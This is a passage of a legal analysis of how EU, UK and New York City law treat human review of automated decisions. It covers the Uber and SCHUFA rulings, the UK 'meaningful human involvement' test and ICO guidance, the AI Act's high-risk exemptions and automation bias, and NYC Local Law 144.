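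The outcome depended largely on the burden of proof. The appeal court required Uber to show that its human review was genuine. The drivers could not have known what happened during the review in Kraków, and they would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that it wasn't genuine. Uber's procedure looks quite demanding on paper, since two reviewers had to agree, but it wasn't enough without evidence about the individual files. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they looked at and why they agreed. The ruling doesn't show how good those records have to be, because Uber produced so little evidence.

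### The fine of 2026

The AP reached a similar conclusion about Uber in August 2026, fining the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for failing to inform them properly. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

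The AP objected to temporary deactivation for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and to permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, cooperated in the investigation and explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The AP therefore didn't have to decide how much human review would have been enough, so the largest penalty under Article 22 adds little to the law on nominal reviewers.

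Sterling reports Uber's argument that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which had persuaded the district court in 2021. But the AP took the view that a driver who suddenly cannot earn anything is significantly affected. If that view is upheld, a company can't freely automate temporary suspensions just because a person handles permanent ones.

Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number does not cover suspensions for suspected fraud or other years. But the dispute over permanent deactivations is partly factual, and the courts may have to re-examine what Uber's employees did.

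### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

Besides using a token reviewer, an organisation can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by splitting the process between two companies, one that runs the software and another that employs the person who signs. German lenders and SCHUFA had split decisions this way for years, and the 2014 judgment had approved it.

The claimant in the 2023 case, whom the Court calls OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, and OQ went to the administrative court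 in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court.

The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court considered the three conditions in turn. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. It dealt with the second condition in one sentence, finding that the score is based solely on automated processing because scoring is a form of profiling. It found that the score significantly affects the person because the Wiesbaden court had established that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The judges also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it.

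Before SCHUFA, a court asked whether a bank employee had a real part in the refusal. Now it can look at the agency, where no employee takes part in producing an individual score, and ask how much the bank relies on that score. A bank employee who approved every refusal used to keep both companies outside the rule, but the employee's habit of agreeing is now evidence that the rule applies to the agency.

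The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. It normally has no contract with the borrower that makes the score necessary, and getting explicit consent from everyone it scores would be difficult. That leaves authorisation by law. Germany has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision met the conditions in Article 22, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

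### How much reliance is enough?

The judgment describes the lender's reliance on the score in several ways. The lender "draws strongly" on it, it plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". These descriptions are not equivalent, because a bank could draw strongly on a score that makes up half of its assessment and still lend to many people who score badly. The Court did not need to choose between them, since all of them were true on the facts it was given.

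The finding about refusals also concerns only low scores. A bank may require a good score but still check income and existing debts before granting a loan. If an applicant has a good enough score but is then refused for low income, it isn't clear whether the score was also a "decision" about that applicant.

A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove reliance on the scores either. Suppose a bank refuses 95 percent of applicants with low scores, but its loan officers would have refused nearly all of the same people from bank statements alone. The officers may then be deciding independently. Testing this would require comparing their decisions with and without the score, or examining cases where the score and the statements support different decisions, but courts rarely get such evidence.

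Another difficulty is that the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. If one bank treats a score as final and another treats it as background, the same score is a decision when it goes to the first bank but perhaps not when it goes to the second. An agency therefore has a reason to ask its customers to confirm in writing that they don't rely too heavily on its scores, though the confirmation would help only to the extent that it matches what they actually do.

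Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did not limit SCHUFA to cases where one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. The CJEU had left room to argue for that limit by stressing that three parties were involved. Two weeks after SCHUFA, the Austrian court ruled on a system that the country's employment service had developed to group jobseekers by their chances of finding work. A lower court had cleared the system because advisers took the final decision on what support someone received. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back, because whether the rule applied depended on how far the computed chances determined the advisers' decisions.

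In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court assumed that Article 22 applied and ruled on the explanation the customer was owed. As Rijo recounts, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. The ruling adds to the burden of falling under Article 22, which gives organisations more reason to stay outside it, but it does not add to what SCHUFA established about reliance on automated scores.

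### An automated filter before a human

Organisations often use software to decide which cases a person will see. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed this practice in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), two years before SCHUFA. They argued that Article 22 seems to assume a single decision at a single moment, and identified five complications with applying it to processes that have several stages.

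An employer might receive 1,000 applications, use software to reject 800, and have a recruiter carefully read the other 200 before hiring ten people. No human has considered the 800 rejected applicants. Binns and Veale call this selective automation, in which human input is adequate in general but absent for some of the people affected. It is sensible to apply the test to each person separately. The Working Party seems to have assumed this, because its guidelines say that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need to draw up a shortlist automatically, and they treat this as a possible case for the contract exception. The employer would not need an exception if a recruiter's later work on the shortlist took the automated filter outside Article 22.

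It is also unclear whether potential effects count or only actual ones. The software could have rejected any of the 1,000 applicants. If potential effects count, all of them were subject to a significant automated decision, and the employer should have informed them all. If only actual effects count, the employer doesn't know whom the rule protects until the software has run, which makes it hard to inform people in advance.

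It is also unclear which step in such a process counts as the decision, and Binns and Veale warned that attention to the final step can distract from earlier ones that matter more. An early automated stage may rule out outcomes that the person at the end would have preferred. For example, a recruiter can't hire someone whose application was automatically filtered out before it reached them, however much authority they have.

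SCHUFA supports Binns and Veale on this last point, because the Court was willing to find the decision in an early step. The judgment is less helpful for rankings. Suppose the software sorts all 1,000 applications by predicted suitability without rejecting any, and the recruiter reads from the top and stops at number 60, having found enough good candidates. Nobody read the other 940 applications or rejected them by any identifiable act. By analogy with SCHUFA, the low rank was probably the decision, since the recruiter drew strongly on it. But the employer could answer that the recruiter was free to keep reading. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find a clear, fair and consistent interpretation for such systems, and the case law so far gives little reason to think they were too pessimistic.

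### The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would drop the wording about a right and allow solely automated decisions with significant effects "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also widen the contract exception, so that a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

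The wider contract exception seems a more important change than the new form of the rule, which critics have concentrated on. At present, a lender that wants to use the exception has to explain why a person couldn't reasonably take the decision. Under the proposal, it would be enough that a credit contract needs a credit decision, which is nearly always true. The proposed "only where" wording would still forbid everything that isn't on the list, although EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise writes that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban.

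The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the test for which decisions the rule covers would not change. But the proposal might weaken the incentive to add a nominal human reviewer, because a lender that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pretend that an employee makes them. The lender would still have to offer human intervention to customers who ask.

The proposal is not yet law, and its change to Article 22 may not survive. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have removed the change. The member states settled their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the main changes to the GDPR in that position and mentions none to Article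 22, which is consistent with the removal but doesn't confirm it. Negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. That may take a while, given the more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and online privacy parts of the package that the privacy organisation noyb analysed in its *Ranking*.

### Copies of "solely" in other countries

The data protection laws of Brazil, Québec, Kenya and South Africa have similar rules on solely automated decisions. South Africa's 2013 law follows the 1995 directive and covers decisions based solely on automated processing intended to produce a profile of a person. Kenya's 2019 law is close to Article 22. Brazil's law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but it no longer requires a human to do the review, because the president vetoed the legislature's 2019 attempt to restore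 that requirement. Québec's rule for businesses, in force since September 2023, permits decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing if the business informs the person and lets them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and in February 2026 replaced it with a test that puts the word "meaningful" in the statute.

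## The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU) with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision can therefore be solely automated even if a person took part, as long as their involvement wasn't meaningful. The EU's data protection authorities had already read "solely" in much the same way in their guidelines, but the UK test is in statute, so British courts now have to apply it.

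The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Its only instruction is that anyone applying the test must consider, along with any other relevant factors, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify which way profiling should count, though the instruction makes little sense unless heavy reliance on a profile points towards a solely automated decision. If a loan officer refuses a customer mainly because of a credit score, a British court could find that the refusal itself was solely automated, whereas in SCHUFA the EU's Court of Justice had to treat the agency's score as the decision. The British approach would put the duties on the lender, which the customer at least knows about, even if the lender can't explain the score.

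Article 22D lets the Secretary of State add to the definition through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations can set out cases in which there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement. For example, they could provide that an employee who spends ten seconds on a file is never meaningfully involved, or that one who clicks "approve" on a fraud alert always is.

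### Police and the intelligence services

Section 80 also added a parallel rule for law enforcement to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as sections 50A to 50D. The definition of a solely automated decision and the instruction on profiling are the same, but only *adverse* effects count. The police can also withhold the usual safeguards, including telling the suspect about the decision, for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Section 50C therefore applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but requires that involvement afterwards if the police withhold the safeguards.

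The intelligence services have a much weaker rule, which covers a decision only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every decision without reading it has had that opportunity, so nominal review is enough to avoid the rule. Because Parliament wrote both tests into the same section, a company would struggle to argue that an opportunity to intervene satisfies the test of meaningful human involvement.

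### What an organisation gains from a reviewer

The old Article 22 in effect prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions. For most personal data, the new articles permit these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, as calling this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The government had considered the old rules too complex, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

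Article 22B still prohibits two kinds of solely automated decision, so the legal effect of involving a human reviewer now depends on the data used and the legal basis for processing it.

| What the decision relies on | Without meaningful human involvement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Allowed, with the four safeguards | The safeguards no longer apply |
| Special category data, such as health records | Prohibited without explicit consent, unless a contract or law provides the ground and there is a substantial public interest | Neither the prohibition nor the safeguards apply |
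| "Recognised legitimate interests", a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes | Prohibited | Neither the prohibition nor the safeguards apply |

In each case the rest of data protection law still applies.

An employer's software might reject 800 of 1,000 applicants. Under the old article, the employer needed either an exception or a recruiter who really considered all 800. Now it can keep the filter, tell the 800 what happened and have someone review the cases of those who ask. If 40 ask, that takes much less work than genuinely reviewing all 800, so the employer has less reason to pretend that a recruiter made the decisions. It still has some reason, because if nobody noticed that the reviewer was nominal, it could avoid the explanations and the 40 reviews. With health data, the incentive to pretend is as strong as before, since the reviewer may be all that makes the decision lawful.

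The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that an older rule, which requires decision-makers to inform themselves adequately, can partly fill this gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He had not established whether the council could select pupils for those schools without the teachers' cooperation, and Lord Diplock considered that he had not informed himself adequately. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable.

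The standard is lenient, though. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether that is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks the standard can adapt, because information about a system becomes more important the more an official relies on it. Even if the courts agree with Huq, the duty wouldn't help someone whom a private lender or employer has turned down.

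### The draft guidance of March 2026

The ICO published its first detailed interpretation of the new articles, in draft, on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses "ADM" (automated decision-making) only for decisions that the new articles cover. An organisation has to establish whether its system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether there is meaningful human involvement.

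A system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects certain cards is applying a rule that a person set in advance, whereas a lettings platform that weighs a person's rental history and payment behaviour before blocking a lease is making a decision. A human can therefore also take a process outside the law's scope by writing the rule beforehand. An employer that automatically rejects everyone without a driving licence could plausibly say that a manager made that decision. The argument is weaker for a minimum score in a recorded interview, because the software scored the candidate even though the manager chose the threshold.

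If there is a significant decision, the ICO expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

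The reviewer should do this for every person affected. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The law firm Slaughter and May sees more emphasis than before on whether the reviewer is capable of the job. None of the draft's five criteria concerns how long the reviewer has, so an organisation has to work out for itself that someone with four seconds per case could hardly assess anything.

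A person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Entering the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the system, since the designer never sees the individual case. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software profiles customers and decides whether to offer them a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The employee's review may satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, but the original decision is still solely automated and subject to the rules.

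Another decision without meaningful human involvement is setting a factory worker's pay for each shift from an algorithm's predictions of productivity, with nobody reviewing the result. Human involvement is meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This case is easy because the manager can see what the system recorded and knows what lateness is. A recruiter looking at a "suitability score" of 41 may not know what would make it wrong. The ICO acknowledges this problem when it explains the instruction on profiling, saying that profiles are often so complex that reviewers find them difficult to explain or challenge.

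The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process that colour-codes candidates. The manager may review some of the "amber" candidates but "rubber-stamps" the rejection of the "red" ones. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on them. This is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described.

### Whether the rules are final

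The guidance appears to have still been a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO then scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

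Ministers have made one relevant set of regulations, which came into force on 12 May 2026 and requires the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. In *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more legal weight than the guidance. But the regulations take their definition of automated decision-making from the Act and don't explain "meaningful". The firm's advisory, published in August, mentions no regulations under Article 22D that explain the term.

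### Evidence of inconsistent practice

The impact assessment published with the draft, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), argues that organisations are unsure what the rules cover and that their oversight varies widely. It cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1 percent of businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among businesses with at least 250 staff, the figure was 10 percent.

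These figures are probably too low. The ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" because automated decision-making is defined by the absence of meaningful human involvement. It concludes that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. That doesn't follow, since an organisation's label for its software is not evidence of what its reviewers do, and human involvement has to be meaningful to take a system outside the definition.

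However, the ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of the more than 30 employers it spoke to between March 2025 and January 2026 were likely making solely automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some may have misclassified tools that made decisions as decision support. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the report can't show how common the problem is nationally. Still, the least compliant employers are unlikely to volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator.

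The impact assessment also cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and 2 percent reported no oversight. This is weak support for the claim that practice is inconsistent. The organisations were reporting on their own practices, and "checking" could mean anything from redoing the work to glancing at it. The survey also covers all uses of AI, most of which may involve no decision about a person.

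The figures for finance are confusing for a different reason. The ICO reports that 55 percent of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but that only 2 percent of those automated uses were fully autonomous. Under the ICO's definition, the other 98 percent would also have to lack meaningful human involvement, so the Bank of England survey that produced the figures evidently used "automated decision-making" more loosely. Most of the uncertainty about the law's coverage concerns that 98 percent, because a person is involved but nobody has established whether the involvement is meaningful.

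For the public sector, the assessment cites an independent count of at least 55 automated tools, ten of which make decisions that affect people's legal rights or have similarly significant effects. It also cites a survey in which 91 percent of adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. This concern explains why politicians care about human involvement, but it is not evidence of how well human reviewers do their job.

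### Should the Act define "meaningful"?

One argument for the statutory test is that it closes the most obvious loophole in the old wording, under which an organisation could argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because one employee had clicked a button. Another is that a flexible word like "meaningful" suits a rule that covers everything from credit limits to prison security. If Parliament had required two minutes per file, for example, organisations would have made reviewers spend that time whether or not they were thinking about the file.

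The objection is that an organisation must classify its own process before anyone else looks at it, using a word the Act leaves undefined. Around half of organisations using automated decision-making in 2024 named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge, according to a study cited by the ICO. A wrong classification can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO considered more detailed guidance specifying which degrees of human involvement count at each stage of automation, along with a review of technical and organisational measures, but rejected the package as too hard to deliver and potentially too burdensome.

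The vagueness is worse for the people affected. Article 22C entitles a rejected applicant to information about a solely automated decision, but an employer that believes its review was meaningful will not send any. The applicant then has to challenge the classification without knowing what the reviewer did. The Amsterdam appeal court solved this problem by making Uber prove that its review was genuine. Section 80 does not assign the burden of proof, so the records the ICO wants organisations to keep could decide many of these cases.

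## EU exemptions for AI that only assists a human decision

Data protection law applies to individual decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies whole systems. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must classify it before putting it on the market. The Act's heaviest obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which include those intended for any use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing, and essential services such as credit and public benefits.

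Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Telling customers that a person must approve every output, for example, does not change what the software is for, so it does not affect whether the software is on the list. Human involvement can support a claim to the exemption, but only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

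The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, more than three months late because it wanted to take stakeholders' comments into account, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

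### The four conditions

A system qualifies if it meets any of four conditions. The examples below are based on the draft guidelines and Recital 53 of the Act.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Would qualify | Would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
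| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Performs a preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they define exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

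The example for condition (d) excludes most of what people call decision support from the exemption. If software produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, the Commission considers its role decisive, even if an official makes the final decision. This makes more sense as a rule for classifying products than as a description of how officials behave, because a provider can't know before the sale how carefully its customers' staff will read the output. It seems too strong as a description, since some officials may reject half of the recommendations.

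Providers can't avoid the rule by splitting a product into modules. A document sorter might qualify for an exemption by itself, but if it works with a scoring module and their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system. It treats AI agents that coordinate with one another the same way.

### "Without proper human review"

Only condition (c) mentions human review. The system must not be meant to "replace or influence" a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The system may therefore lead to a changed decision, as long as a person properly reviews the case first. The European Commission acknowledges that this allows the software a more substantive role than the other conditions do.

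The human assessment must be complete before the software runs, and the software may only compare it with earlier decisions. The reviewer must then carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that considers both the evidence behind the original assessment and the software's output. The software should also give information about any discrepancy it flags. The Commission's explanation of "proper" review doesn't cover how much time or training the reviewer needs.

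The Commission's examples of systems that could qualify include one that analyses eligibility checks public officials have already completed. Suppose a benefits office has decided 5,000 claims, and the software finds that one official refused applicants without payslips while colleagues accepted bank statements. A quality controller reads the files and decides whether the difference matters. The provider can rely on condition (c) because the software hasn't proposed an outcome in a pending case or rated the official's performance.

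A similar tool for recruitment does not qualify for the exemption. It looks for deviations from a company's earlier hiring decisions, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. This applies even though the people profiled are the company's recruiters and not the applicants.

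The AI Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, and neither is customs software that estimates the risk of a shipment from its route and container number. Scoring a job interview or predicting whether someone will repay a loan is clearly profiling. Under the AI Act, profiling rules out the exemption, whereas in UK data protection law it is one factor in judging whether a human was meaningfully involved. The profiling rule probably excludes more systems than the narrow reading of the four conditions does, because so many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people.

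### Providers assess themselves

No authority has to approve a provider's claim to the exemption before the system goes on sale. The provider must document why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. To judge what a system is for, they can look at advertising and sales material as well as the manual. The European Commission explains in the general part of its draft that a disclaimer in the terms of service won't help a provider that promotes high-risk uses elsewhere.

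Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Article 6(3) exemption because a person may rely too heavily on software that was only meant to support a decision, and because the article sets no standards for what the person must do or how anyone could verify it. The paper predates the draft guidelines, which address part of the objection by keeping software that recommends outcomes in the high-risk category.

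The rest of the objection still applies to condition (c). Suppose the quality controller at the benefits office reverses every decision the software flags and never opens the files. The system was exempt because its provider intended a proper review, but the exemption means that the Act's human oversight duties don't require the office to give the controller the training or authority for one. An authority might argue that the office has changed the system's intended purpose, which includes its conditions of use, and has therefore taken on a provider's obligations under Article 25, but it would first have to find out what the controller was doing.

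### The amendments of 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the exemption in Article 6(3) unchanged. The paragraphs it added to Article 6 (1a to 1c) concern safety components and products that need third-party checks. The Commission can still add or modify conditions for the exemption without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The regulation kept the duty to register exempt systems but shortened the database entry. The entry will still show which condition a provider relies on, but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where they offer the system.

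The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, including the one on human oversight.

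### Human oversight as a duty

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, and providing it doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the human oversaw the system effectively.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can "remain aware" of it. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other psychological bias.

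Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the right organisation. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. All of these can affect automation bias, yet Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have this duty, to the extent that deployers control the causes of the bias. This is a plausible reading of Article 26's requirement that overseers have the "necessary" training and support, but a deployer could reply that legislators named the bias in another article and left it out of this one.

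It is also unclear how much a provider has to do. The easiest option is a paragraph in the manual warning that people tend to trust software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. They want technical standards to refer to current research on how to reduce this bias. They also see a risk that providers will make overseers too suspicious of the software. Overseers might then reject correct outputs, which can also harm people.

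The duty would be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision rarely shows whether its maker was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the overseer's instructions and the time stamps on decisions. The time stamps could show, for example, that an employee spends four seconds on each application.

Often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats a hiring tool's results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. The tool shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent, so the shortlist is unfair by the provider's standard. An overseer who accepts it may have deferred to the software or may have had good reasons to think the shortlist fair. EU discrimination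 law doesn't oblige the overseer to use the provider's threshold, so accepting the shortlist doesn't prove automation bias.

### Compliance with Article 14 and the GDPR

A deployer might expect that effective human oversight under the AI Act also keeps its decisions from being "solely automated" under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities encouraged this idea in a 2021 opinion on the draft Act by describing qualified human oversight as a way to ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR.

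Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act does not settle whether a decision is solely automated. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly the lender relied on the score in practice, whereas the AI Act's duties mostly concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight. Suppose a bank buys well-designed credit software, trains its loan officers and warns them about automation bias, but the officers still refuse almost everyone with a low score. The bank may have done what Articles 14 and 26 require, but the score could still be a solely automated decision.

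The argument is strongest when the score comes from a separate agency, as it did in SCHUFA. If the bank calculates the score itself, the argument would succeed only if a court extended the reasoning to a single organisation, as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have made the human's role relevant to compensation. It was meant to help people bring claims under national fault rules for harm caused by an AI system's output. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harmful output.

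Recital 15 excluded cases in which a person assessed a situation and then acted, and the AI system only supplied information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act, so proving causation would be no harder than in a case without AI, and the existing fault rules would be enough.

That reasoning works if the person who acted was at fault. Suppose an official wrongly stops someone's benefits on the advice of software that had always been reliable. The official may have behaved reasonably, while the developer tested an update carelessly. The claimant would then have to prove the developer's fault and its effect on the advice, which the directive was supposed to help with. The exclusion also fitted poorly with the AI Act, which treats software that recommends an outcome in a benefits case as high-risk even if an official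 makes the decision.

Sandra Wachter criticised the proposal in a 2024 paper on loopholes in the AI Act and the EU's liability proposals. Wilson and colleagues cite the paper when arguing that the exclusion encouraged companies to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. A company that added a nominal reviewer might still not have qualified for the exclusion, because the recital required a human assessment as well as a human act. But the claimant would have had to show that no real assessment took place, possibly without the directive's help with evidence.

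The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a decision made with AI still have to rely on national fault rules and the EU's law on defective products.

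## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Whether the law covers a program depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, so the same tool can be covered at one company and not at another. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the provider classifies a hiring tool once for all its customers.

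### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as a process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, which the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because software can substantially assist a decision that a person makes. However, the definition doesn't cover all software that helps with a decision. It omits the word "support", which a separate sentence on exclusions lists alongside "substantially assist". This suggests that the Council saw a difference between the two terms.

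An employer that uses a covered tool must publish a summary of the latest bias audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

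The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department, which enforces the law, says in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although discrimination law still applies.

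The original 2020 bill put the main duty on vendors, who would have had to provide a bias audit before selling a product (Maurer, 2020, *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*). The final law moved the duty to employers, so coverage came to depend on how each employer uses the software. Civil society groups had wanted a broader definition. A November 2020 letter from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Re Int 1894-2020 Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, called the bill's definition "underinclusive" and suggested covering any system that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment. That wording would probably cover a score that a recruiter only glances at.

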